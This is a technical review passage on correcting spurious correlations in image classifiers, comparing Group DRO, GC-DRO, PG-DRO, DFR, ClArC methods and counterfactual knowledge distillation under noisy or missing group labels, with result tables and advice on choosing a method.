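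The table gives test results in percent for the five datasets with a complete set of SpRAy labels.

| Dataset | AGA: ERM | AGA: true labels | AGA: SpRAy labels | WGA: ERM | WGA: true labels | WGA: SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 61.3 | 64.2 | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 56.3 | 59.6 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
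| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

SpRAy's labels lower AGA by less than one point and WGA by 2.5 points on average over the five datasets. The small average change in WGA combines a 37-point drop on Camelyon17 with a 36-point gain on CelebA Smiling. The averages also leave out the four datasets for which SpRAy didn't produce a full set of usable labels.

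The quality of the labels doesn't predict these changes. On Squares, where the labels were nearly perfect, the results changed by no more than three points, as one would expect. But CelebA Smiling had the worst labels in the table and the largest improvement. In Camelyon17, nine of the 11 images in the inferred minority group belonged there, and SpRAy missed only one true member. With the illustrative losses used earlier, that group's loss would be 1.65 instead of 2.0, so dilution hardly explains why WGA fell below the uncorrected model's.

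Follicles fits the dilution argument better. SpRAy missed 55 of the 125 large immature follicles, and more than a third of the images it labeled as small growing follicles were large. Group DRO's gain in AGA over ERM shrank from 6.7 points to 1.0. The drop in WGA from 66.7% to 59.3% is less informative, because Follicles has only about 150 test images. The WGA figures are consistent with groups of 24 to 27 images, so the drop could come from two images.

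Delzer and Bender report one figure per setting, without standard deviations, so it is unclear how much of the change on Camelyon17 and CelebA Smiling could be chance. Their results for another method, P-ClArC, give some idea, because they show that WGA can change by 30 points when the labels are almost identical. P-ClArC removes the estimated direction of the spurious attribute from the network's features. On the asymmetric version of Squares, its WGA fell from 63.0% to 32.2% with SpRAy's labels, although at least 98% of the labels in every group were correct.

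There is also some evidence that SpRAy's labels hurt performance on Camelyon17. All four methods that use group labels had a lower WGA with them. Group DRO lost 37 points, P-ClArC 33, RR-ClArC 20 and DFR three. On CelebA Smiling, two of the four improved and two got worse, which looks more like chance.

### Wrong labels in the validation set

Delzer and Bender attribute the cases where SpRAy's labels gave better results mainly to the validation sets, which had only two images per minority group for every dataset except Follicles. Group DRO had few settings to tune, but each run had several hundred epochs to choose from, so the chosen one could easily have scored well by chance. The choice also depended on AGA, which can rise while WGA falls. On CelebA Smiling with true labels, Group DRO raised AGA by five points and lowered WGA by 2.5.

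Wrong labels make selection worse, because the score then measures accuracy on the wrong groups. Take two hypothetical classifiers for CelebA Smiling. The first looks only at the watermark, so it gets 100% in both majority groups and 0% in both minority groups. Its true AGA is 50%. The second gets 80% in every group. If the validation labels have the same errors as SpRAy's labels overall, the first classifier's scores in the four inferred groups are:

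- 99% for unsmiling faces with a faint watermark
- 80% for unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, since 24 of the 30 have a faint one
- 42% for smiling faces with a faint watermark, since five of the 12 have a bold one
- 99% for smiling faces with a bold watermark

The average is 80% for both the classifier that ignores the face and the much better one. Their WGA would still differ, at 42% and 80%, but the inferred group with the lowest score would have only two or three validation images.

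Something similar happened with RR-ClArC, which fine-tunes the network while penalizing its sensitivity to the spurious attribute's direction. Delzer and Bender compared the validation and test scores of the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation AGA. They did not repeat this analysis for Group DRO, though they also selected its models by validation AGA.

On CelebA Smiling, model selection worked well with true labels, and the chosen model had a test AGA of 68.7%. With SpRAy's labels, the test scores of the top 20 models varied widely, but their validation scores did not reflect this, and the chosen model had a test AGA of only 57.0%. Another of the top 20, also trained with SpRAy's labels, did about as well on the test set as the best model trained with true labels. SpRAy's labels were therefore good enough for training, and the main problem was the wrong labels in the validation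 set.

On Follicles, choosing a model by validation score was unreliable even with true group labels. Some of the top 20 models did worse on test images than the uncorrected network, though the model with the highest validation score also did best on the test set, with an AGA of 79.8%. With SpRAy's labels, choosing by validation score was little better than choosing at random. The selected model had an AGA of 68.8%, compared with 72.5% for the uncorrected network. Follicles has far more than two validation images per minority group, so a shortage of images is a less convincing explanation here. Delzer and Bender considered whether SpRAy had found a different spurious correlation, but the clusters seemed to follow follicle size, as intended.

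On the symmetric version of Squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, validation scores were too high but followed the general trend of the test scores. With SpRAy's labels, the model that ranked first in validation was also the best on the test set.

### When no weighting can remove the correlation

Wrong group labels in the training data can make Group DRO fail even when selection works. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, call a partition clean if each group contains a single combination of class and spurious attribute. In an imperfect partition, groups mix combinations in such a way that no weighting of the groups gives the balanced distribution in which the spurious attribute does not help predict the class.

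The example has a binary attribute $S$, a binary class $Y$ and two groups of equal size. The table shows how often $Y = 1$ for each value of $S$.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $S = 0$ | 50% | 0% |
| $S = 1$ | 100% | 50% |

Assume that both values of $S$ are equally common in each group, and give group 2 a weight of $q$ and group 1 the rest. In the weighted data,

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}0) = \Big(1 - \frac{q}{2}\Big) - \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

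The difference is 50 points for every $q$. Giving group 2 more weight emphasizes the examples with $S = 1$ and $Y = 0$, which break the correlation, but also those with $S = 0$ and $Y = 0$, which follow it.

SpRAy's labels for CelebA Smiling have the same flaw. By shifting weight between the two inferred groups of unsmiling faces, Group DRO can vary the weighted share with bold watermarks from 0.9% to 20%. For smiling faces, the range is 42% to 99%. These ranges don't overlap, so bold watermarks stay more common among smiling faces whatever the weights. If the majority groups are nearly pure, the ranges overlap only when the precisions of the two inferred minority groups add up to at least 100%, and here they add up to 78%. The labels for the other four datasets in the results table allow a balanced weighting.

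Labels that fail this test can still be useful. The most favorable weights would reduce the gap between the classes from 96 percentage points to 22, so Group DRO could still improve on ERM. But the failure makes it even less likely that the quality of SpRAy's labels explains why Group DRO did better with them than with true labels on CelebA Smiling.

Low precision matters less when only one class is unbalanced. In the CelebA experiment by Nam and colleagues with 993 labels, only about 39% of the people inferred to be blond men would have been men, yet Group DRO reached a WGA of 86.7%. About half the people who aren't blond are men, so suitable weights could make men 39% of both classes. The group of blond men was also large, with more than 1,000 true members.

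Zhou and colleagues tested imperfect partitions on three datasets. For CelebA, they designed two groups that work against each other. The second contains all 1,387 blond men, but also 48,749 dark-haired women and 1,387 dark-haired men, so even if Group DRO puts all its weight on this group, blond men get less than 3% of it. For MultiNLI, they divided the negation words into two sets and mixed these across groups. For a dataset of about 100,000 tweets labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, with the writer's dialect as the spurious attribute, they divided the tweets by dialect but not by class. In another test, they used k-means to sort the tweets into eight clusters by meaning.

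The table gives WGA in percent, averaged over five runs. GC-DRO is the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose.

| Dataset and imperfect partition | ERM | Group DRO, clean partition | Group DRO, imperfect partition | GC-DRO, imperfect partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, two conflicting groups | 40.1 | 86.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 |
| MultiNLI, three conflicting groups | 70.8 | 77.9 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Tweets, dialect only | 34.3 | 56.0 | 35.2 | 48.4 |
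| Tweets, eight clusters | 34.3 | 56.0 | 32.8 | 45.1 |

With imperfect groups, Group DRO did about as well as ERM in all four cases. Model selection can't explain this, because Zhou and colleagues chose every model by its accuracy on the true validation groups. The CelebA and MultiNLI partitions are deliberately adversarial, so they show how far performance can fall, not the effect of typical errors. The two partitions of the tweets are more realistic, since a project could easily have only dialect labels or clusters.

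### Weighting examples within a group

GC-DRO, short for group-conditional DRO, weights individual examples as well as groups. Group DRO's adversary chooses only a distribution $q(g)$ over groups. GC-DRO's adversary also chooses a distribution over the examples within each group, subject to

$$q(g) \le \frac{p_{\text{train}}(g)}{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{N} \le q(x,y \mid g) \le \frac{1}{\beta\, n_g}.$$

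Here $p_{\text{train}}(g)$ is the group's share of the training data, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants between 0 and 1 that limit how far the weights can rise. In practice, the algorithm updates the group weights at every step. Once per epoch, or when WGA on the validation set drops, it also does the following within each group:

1. Sort the examples by loss, highest first.
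2. Multiply the losses of the first few by $1/\beta$. Their share of the group is $\beta(N - n_g)/(N - \beta n_g)$, which is smaller for larger groups.
3. Multiply the losses of all the others by $n_g/N$.

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the procedure multiplies the losses of about six of the 30 images from CelebA Smiling by 5 and the rest by 0.03. If the six true members have the highest losses, the group's average rises from 0.48 back to about 2.0. In the group of 470, the procedure selects about 55 images, which would include the four missed members. GC-DRO can counteract both kinds of error in this example.

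The example works only because every minority image has a higher loss than every majority image. GC-DRO therefore relies on the same assumption as JTT and other error-based methods, and it fails in the same way when the model memorizes the training data. It would also give extra weight to images with the wrong class label, since their losses tend to be high.

GC-DRO also lowers average accuracy. It averaged 89.3% on CelebA with the imperfect partition, compared with 95.8% for Group DRO, and 70.7% on the clustered tweets, compared with 80.5%. Its WGA on the tweets varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 7 points for both partitions. Zhou and colleagues used a lower $\beta$ for imperfect partitions (0.1 to 0.25) than for clean ones (0.5), so a user needs some idea of how bad the labels are to choose $\beta$.

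Zhou and colleagues contrast GC-DRO with a 2020 method by Wang and others (not the team behind ProME) that handles noisy labels for protected groups, such as those defined by race or gender. That method requires an estimate of how the noisy labels relate to the true ones, which Zhou and colleagues point out is not readily available. A project could obtain one by hand-labeling a sample, but the sample would have to be large to include enough members of a small minority group.

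### Probabilistic groups

Another remedy is to keep the labeler's uncertainty. If a classifier estimates a 55% chance that a background is land, a hard label treats the image as if the answer were certain. Ghosal and Li instead assign 0.55 of the image to the land group of its class and 0.45 to the water group. Their objective, PG-DRO, is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat Q_{ig}\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat Q_{ig},$$

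where $\hat Q_{ig}$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary Group DRO with the size adjustment.

The next table compares hard labels and probabilities from the same kind of labeler. The supervised labeler was trained only on group-labeled validation images, the semi-supervised one also used unlabeled training images, and the zero-shot one needed no group labels. The figures are WGA in percent, with hard labels first.

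| Labeler | Group labels available | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | validation set | 88.0 / 91.0 | 88.6 / 90.0 |
| Supervised | 5% of validation set | 87.5 / 89.2 | 87.5 / 89.4 |
| Semi-supervised | validation set | 89.0 / 91.0 | 89.8 / 89.8 |
| Semi-supervised | 5% of validation set | 87.1 / 89.2 | 86.7 / 87.8 |
| Zero-shot | none | 87.6 / 89.4 | 87.8 / 88.8 |

Probabilities did better than hard labels in nine of the ten comparisons, by up to three points, and equally well in the other. The consistency is more convincing than the size of any one difference, since the main PG-DRO results have standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.9 points. The hard-label results for the semi-supervised labeler are identical to those Nam and colleagues published for SSA, so the four comparisons that use them probably involve separately tuned training runs.

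Ghosal and Li report that PG-DRO also matched or slightly beat Group DRO with ground-truth labels, which scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. They argue that some true labels are too definite, because some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water. The differences on the image datasets are too small to confirm this. The gap was wider on CivilComments, where PG-DRO scored 73.6% and Group DRO with all labels scored 69.1%.

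Whether probabilities reduce dilution depends on how confident the labeler is about the majority. Return to the 500 unsmiling faces in CelebA Smiling, and suppose a labeler gives the following probabilities of a bold watermark:

- 0.9 for each of the six true members that SpRAy found
- 0.6 for each of the 24 false members
- 0.4 for each of the four missed members
- 0.01 for each of the remaining 466 faces

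The group's loss is then 0.61, compared with 0.48 for hard labels. If the probability for the 466 faces is 0.05 instead of 0.01, they add the equivalent of 23 false members and the loss falls to 0.40, which is worse than with hard labels. For a rare group, the labeler's small probabilities therefore have to be accurate. SpRAy can't supply such probabilities when a person draws the clusters by hand, because each image is either inside a cluster or outside it.

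### Correct labels for groups that change

Even with ground-truth group labels, Group DRO improved WGA only slightly on CelebA Blond, from 38.2% to 39.4% on the symmetric version and from 40.6% to 43.0% on the asymmetric one. Delzer and Bender suggest this is because the ERM network had already fitted its training images perfectly, leaving little loss to reweight, and because the eight training images in a minority group may not represent it well.

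Jo and colleagues studied the second problem by changing what the minority groups looked like between training and testing, while keeping every group label correct. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. On CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing. On colored digits, they rotated the digits in one minority group 90 degrees in testing.

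Their remedy extends the set of distributions that Group DRO guards against. Besides changing the proportions of the groups, the adversary can move each example a limited distance in the network's feature space:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[ \max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell\big(h_\theta(z'), y\big) \Big], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

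Here $z(x)$ is the input to the network's last layer, $h_\theta$ is that layer, and $\epsilon$ is a constant to tune. Small groups get a larger radius because their few examples are a less reliable guide to the whole group. For waterbirds on land, the radius is about eight times as large as for landbirds on land. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Move the features of an example in the direction that increases its loss, and pull them back if they go beyond the radius.
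2. Update the group weights using the new loss, as in Group DRO.
3. Update the network on the moved features.

The table shows WGA in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Jo and colleagues' method, original | Group DRO, shifted | Jo and colleagues' method, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
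| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

On CelebA, Group DRO lost almost 30 points even though every image had its benchmark group label. The new method recovered about 12 of those points. These shifts are artificial and fairly extreme, since a real training set would probably include a few blond men with glasses. The method uses the group labels to set each example's radius and weight, so it addresses unrepresentative groups, not wrong labels.

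Both methods did better on Waterbirds after the shift, which looks odd. Jo and colleagues trace this to labels that researchers had treated as ground truth but that wrongly class three species of landbird as waterbirds. A wrong class label also puts an image in the wrong group, since the class is half of the group label. When they corrected these labels in the original dataset, the WGA of Group DRO rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. That gain is larger than most of the differences between methods on Waterbirds.

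## How far methods without group labels fall short, and what to choose

A project without reliable group labels can use a method that is said not to need them. How much accuracy it loses depends on the method, how its developers tuned it and which baseline they compared it with. The table gives WGA in percent from a recent comparison by Garg and colleagues, which sorts methods by the group labels they use. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) builds on JTT by rearranging the inferred groups in the network's feature space. The colored digits are the five-class version.

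| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-MNIST | Colored digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7 | 89.3 | 96.8 | 78.5 |
| DFR | validation | 92.1 | 86.9 | 97.1 | – |
| CnC | validation | 88.5 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 77.4 |
| EIIL | validation | 87.3 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 72.8 |
| JTT | validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 92.2 | 74.5 |
| ExMap | none claimed | 92.5 | 84.4 | 96.7 | – |
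| Neural classification trees | none claimed | 88.0 | 86.1 | 93.7 | 72.9 |
| GEORGE | none claimed | 76.2 | 53.7 | 95.7 | 76.4 |
| ERM | none | 63.3 | 40.3 | 93.9 | 0.0 |

Taken at face value, the results show only a small loss from doing without group labels. The trees are 2.7 points below Group DRO on Waterbirds and 3.2 below on CelebA, and on both datasets they achieve about nine tenths of Group DRO's gain over ERM. ExMap is ahead of Group DRO on Waterbirds and 4.9 points behind on CelebA.

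Choosing the wrong label-free method lowers performance much more. GEORGE scores 32 points below the trees on CelebA but beats them on both digit datasets, so a user without labels would have had trouble picking the better method in advance.

Garg and colleagues also tested the methods on photographs of skin lesions, and say their trees did best at every level of supervision. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. With the colored patches left out, it was 0.924 for the trees, 0.923 for Group DRO and 0.922 for ERM, with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.003. Because ERM did about as well as Group DRO, this dataset can't show how much group labels help.

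### Copied figures and different baselines

On Waterbirds and CelebA, Garg and colleagues ran only their own trees and copied every other figure from earlier papers. This matters because published ERM results on Waterbirds range from 60.0% to at least 76.8%, a wider spread than most of the gaps in the table. The 76.8% comes from Chakraborty and colleagues, who built ExMap. ExMap gains 15.7 points over their own baseline, but appears to gain 29.2 over the ERM figure in the table.

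The low scores for GEORGE have a similar explanation. In the table, GEORGE passes its clusters to Group DRO, while ExMap passes them to DFR. When Chakraborty and colleagues used DFR for both, the gap on CelebA was 1.1 points instead of 30.7. The rest of the gap in the table comes from the change of training method and other differences between the two sets of experiments.

Garg and colleagues did run most of the methods themselves on U-MNIST, with the same hyperparameter search budget, so those figures are easier to compare. DFR reached 97.1% with validation labels, and ExMap reached 96.7% without them. But ERM already gets 93.9% on this dataset, which leaves little room for improvement, and JTT, CnC and the trees all scored below ERM.

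The running times also suggest that the methods were compared under unequal conditions. ExMap took 70 minutes on CelebA to train a network by ERM, compute heatmaps, cluster them and retrain the last layer. DFR took 148 minutes even though it skips the heatmaps and clustering, so the ERM stages probably differed in length. No method is slow enough to avoid for that reason, since the slowest run on Waterbirds and CelebA, JTT on Waterbirds, took nine and a half hours on one high-end graphics card.

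Independent benchmarks would help, because the people who run them have no method to promote. According to Delzer and Bender, such studies, including the one by Yang and colleagues, often report mixed results and sometimes find that ERM matches or beats the methods designed to improve on it.

### Hidden use of group labels

A label-free method can still depend on group labels if its hyperparameters were chosen with them. Chakraborty and colleagues, who developed ExMap, write that they used the hyperparameters from the baseline papers. Those in the JTT and DFR papers were chosen with group labels, so it is unclear whether true labels influenced ExMap's results.

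JTT shows how much this could matter, since it does only about as well as ERM in the table when it has no validation labels. Some methods, such as MaskTune, need less tuning. MaskTune hides the image regions that a classifier relies on most, then fine-tunes the classifier so that it has to find other features. Chakraborty and colleagues list it at 86.4% on Waterbirds and 78.0% on CelebA with no group labels at all.

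The selection procedure is best documented for the trees. Garg and colleagues used an automatic search to try 50 to 100 settings per dataset and scored each by the pseudo-WGA, the lowest validation accuracy over the tree's own branches. They then checked whether this score ranks stopping points in the same order as the true WGA. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on colored digits and 0.87 on Waterbirds. It was 0.71 on the skin lesions and only 0.43 on U-MNIST, where ERM classifies many of the rare eights correctly and the hard branch is less distinct.

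Pseudo-WGA can rank models well and still misstate their worst-group accuracy. On CelebA it averaged 70%, while the true figure on test images was 86%. On U-MNIST it averaged 78%, compared with 94%. Someone using the trees can therefore choose a stopping point without group labels but can't report the model's accuracy on the worst group.

### Class balancing

ERM with balanced classes is probably the fairest baseline for a method without group labels, because class labels are already available. Balancing means drawing equally often from each class or giving the rarer class more weight, which takes a line or two of code.

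On CelebA, balancing the classes reduces how strongly gender counts against a blond man. The training set has 48 non-blond men for each blond one. Balancing multiplies the weight of blond people, relative to everyone else, by 5.7, which lowers the odds against a man being blond from 48 to 1 to about 8 to 1. Evidence from the hair can then outweigh those odds more easily.

Among women, the same factor changes the odds of being blond from 3 to 1 against to almost 2 to 1 in favor. A woman's odds of being blond are about 15 times a man's both before and after balancing, so the correlation remains. A classifier that used only gender would now label every woman blond and every man not blond, so its WGA would be 0%.

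On CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced retraining of the last layer reaches a WGA of 73.7%, while ERM usually scores between 40% and 48%. The networks come from different papers, but balancing the classes seems to provide more than half of the benefit that readers of the table would attribute to inferred groups. ExMap's 84.4% and the trees' 86.1% are still clearly better, but they lead class-balanced retraining by 11 to 12 points, compared with 44 to 46 points over ERM at 40%.

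On Waterbirds, where the validation set already balances the backgrounds, the same retraining does as well as any method in the table. Balancing the classes has no effect if they are already the same size, as in most of Delzer and Bender's datasets.

CelebA is therefore the most informative of these benchmarks. On it, the best methods without group labels seem to fall three to five points short of methods that use them. That estimate applies to a training set whose smallest group has 1,387 images.

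### Corrections for very small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on datasets where most minority groups have only eight training images. Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use group labels, while counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) does not.

The ClArC methods look for the direction in which a network's features change when the spurious attribute changes. Let $a$ be the features of an image at some layer and $q$ its attribute value, 0 or 1. Within one class, the direction is

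$$v = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[a, q]}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}.$$

For a binary attribute this is simply the mean features of the images with $q = 1$ minus the mean features of those with $q = 0$. The images have to come from one class, because otherwise $v$ would also contain the difference between the classes. (The experiments also tried the weights of a linear classifier as $v$, which usually worked less well.)

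P-ClArC scales $v$ to length 1 and gives every image the same value along it:

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top (a - z),$$

where $z$ is the mean of the images with $q = 0$. Take two features, the first for the watermark and the second for the smile, with $v = (1, 0)$ and $z = (0.5, 1)$. An image with features $(3, 2)$ becomes $(0.5, 2)$, so its watermark now looks average and its smile is unchanged. If the estimate of the direction is off and gives $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, the image becomes about $(0.9, 0.4)$ and most of the smile disappears too. Eight images are a weak basis for estimating a direction among hundreds of features.

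RR-ClArC leaves the features as they are and changes the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \big(\nabla_a [\,m \cdot f(a)\,] \cdot v\big)^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $f(a)$ contains the class scores the rest of the network computes from $a$, and $m$ weights the classes, often with random signs. The added term is large if a small step along $v$ changes the scores. When only the final linear layer comes after $a$, the gradient is a combination of that layer's weights, and the added term pushes the gradient to be perpendicular to $v$.

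The two methods differ in how hard they are to tune. Fine-tuning with P-ClArC never took more than 25 epochs, but the best layer was hard to guess. On the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, layer 1 had the best validation score, while layer 6 would have been best on test images. RR-ClArC sometimes took over 200 epochs, and Delzer and Bender searched values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 million. Small changes in RR-ClArC's settings could change the results drastically.

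### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

CFKD adds new minority examples to the training set instead of giving more weight to the old ones. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a student, which is the biased classifier, and a teacher, who knows the subject:

1. Train an image generator on the same data as the student.
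2. For each image, use the generator to make a *counterfactual*, a version changed just enough for the student to predict the other class.
3. Show the teacher both versions and ask whether the class has really changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the new image to the training set with its original class. Delzer and Bender discard the others.
5. Retrain the student on the enlarged set. In Delzer and Bender's experiments this meant only the last layer.

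Suppose a student relies on the watermark in CelebA Smiling. The generator starts from an unsmiling face with a faint watermark and makes the watermark bolder until the student predicts "smiling". The teacher still labels the face as not smiling, so the image joins the training set as an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. This adds an example to a minority group without anyone naming or labeling the watermark.

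CFKD chooses between versions of the student by *feedback accuracy*, the share of validation counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the class changed. A student that has stopped using the watermark should produce counterfactuals in which the mouth changes. Because CFKD creates its own minority images, it can work even when the minority groups are empty and Group DRO and DFR have no minority images to train on.

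CFKD still requires human work, even though it doesn't need group labels. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. At five seconds each, a human teacher would need about five and a half hours to judge them, four times as long as labeling the attribute by hand. At the specialist's rate used earlier, the 4,000 judgments would cost $10,000 and the 1,000 labels $2,500. Judging a pair also takes knowledge of the class, even if the spurious attribute is as simple as a watermark.

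### Results with eight images per minority group

The next table gives test results in percent, AGA first and WGA second. Group DRO, DFR and the ClArC methods all had ground-truth group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
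| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
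| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

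CFKD does much better than the other methods on AGA, with an average gain over ERM of 19 points, compared with 7 for Group DRO. Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD is the most consistently effective method.

The methods compare differently on WGA, which Group DRO is designed to raise. Group DRO gains 26 points on average, about as many as P-ClArC, and RR-ClArC is within three points of CFKD. But Group DRO loses accuracy in the other groups. On the symmetric version of Squares, it gets about half of the minority images right, up from almost none. Its AGA of 61.3% then implies an accuracy of a little over 70% in the two large groups, which ERM had classified almost perfectly.

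CFKD failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the tissue images from two hospitals. Its AGA stayed at 75.4% and its WGA fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO's WGA was 75.6%. CFKD's WGA was also below Group DRO's on the symmetric version. These results weaken the case for using CFKD in medicine, where it might be most useful.

The experiments also put Group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage, since both started from a network that had already fitted most of its training images. DFR had to reuse 32 of those images, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so there was hardly any loss left to reduce. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, and the network classified 81.6% of them correctly before retraining. DFR came second in AGA and first in WGA on that dataset. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that images held out from the network's training would probably have helped,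 but they wanted every method to start from the same data.

CFKD, however, had an unusually good teacher for these results, a second network that stood in for a human expert and was trained on a version of the data with equally large groups. Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD was at a disadvantage because its competitors received perfect group labels. But a teacher trained on balanced data supplies information about minority images that a project with eight such images wouldn't have, unless its experts are equally reliable.

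Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on Squares, with the correlation weakened so that the background matched the class in about 80% of the images. The human improved the student, but less than the network did. With a teacher who answered at random, the student did no better than chance, so the benefit depends on the teacher's answers and not just on the extra images.

The counterfactual generator matters as much as the teacher. With three older methods of making counterfactuals, AGA on Camelyon17 stayed at 55.3% or fell to as low as 48.4%. Only Bender and colleagues' own method improved results on all three datasets they tested. Starting from a better network also narrows CFKD's lead over DFR. The lead was 6.8 points with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Camelyon17, and 1.6 points with a last layer trained on the features of UNI, a large network for tissue images.

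Delzer and Bender have a stake in CFKD. Bender introduced it with other colleagues in 2023, and both co-wrote the 2025 paper. The two papers also report different results for its competitors. On Follicles, the 2025 paper lists an AGA of 65.9% for the uncorrected network and 73.3% for DFR, while the 2026 paper lists 72.5% and 82.7%. CFKD has 83.9% in both, so its lead over DFR shrinks from 10.6 points to 1.2. A test with human teachers, run by a group with no stake in any of the methods, would be more useful than another benchmark of the same kind.

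### Choosing with full group labels

If every training and validation image has a group label, Group DRO is the natural choice, with the size adjustment and either strong weight decay or early stopping. It should start from a network that hasn't yet fitted the training images. DFR is worth running too, because retraining the last layer takes almost no time once the network exists. Whichever method does better on the validation set can then be used.

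The remaining labeling work is to check the smallest groups a second time. The main risk is a second spurious attribute that the labels don't cover, such as the object next to the car in UrbanCars.

If the smallest group has only ten images, better labels won't help much, and the project needs more images from that group. Even with 16 validation images, a group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 10 percentage points if the true accuracy is 80%. RR-ClArC had the best average among the methods that use group labels in this situation, but without enough validation images, nobody can tell which of its many settings worked.

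### Choosing with a few hundred labels

A few hundred group labels are best used to find examples of the rare group, which DFR can then train on. On CelebA, about 190 labels are enough to find 100 blond men if a vision-language model first flags the blond images likely to show men.

Another 310 or so labels would supply 100 images from each of the other three groups, bringing the total to about 500 labels and 42 minutes of work. Half of the images can go into a balanced set of 200 for training the last layer and the other half into validation, where 50 blond men give a standard error of about 6 points. The ERM network shouldn't train on any of these images.

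The main risk is that the search finds only the easy images, which makes the measured worst-group accuracy too high. Labeling a random sample of the unflagged images guards against this.

DFR may also fail because the last layer is the wrong one to retrain. Delzer and Bender suspect this for Squares, where both features are simple and the earlier layers probably separate them better. In that case, a predictor trained on the available group labels can fill in the missing ones, as in Nam and colleagues' method, and Group DRO can then adjust the whole network.

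### Choosing with a named but unlabeled attribute

Once someone has named the attribute, a team can usually get a few hundred labels in an afternoon. It should first check existing records, which may already list the hospital or scanner for every image. Otherwise, it can label the training set using a vision-language model or a set of generated concept pictures. Group DRO can then use these labels, preferably as probabilities, as in Ghosal and Li's method.

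The labeling work is writing the descriptions and checking about 100 images from each inferred minority group. In a case like CelebA Smiling, with two minority groups and nearly pure majority groups, Group DRO can't fully remove the correlation unless the percentages of correctly assigned images in the two minority groups add up to at least 100%.

The main danger is a labeler that shares the classifier's bias. Model selection should therefore use the hand-checked images, not the inferred groups.

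### Choosing when the attribute is unknown

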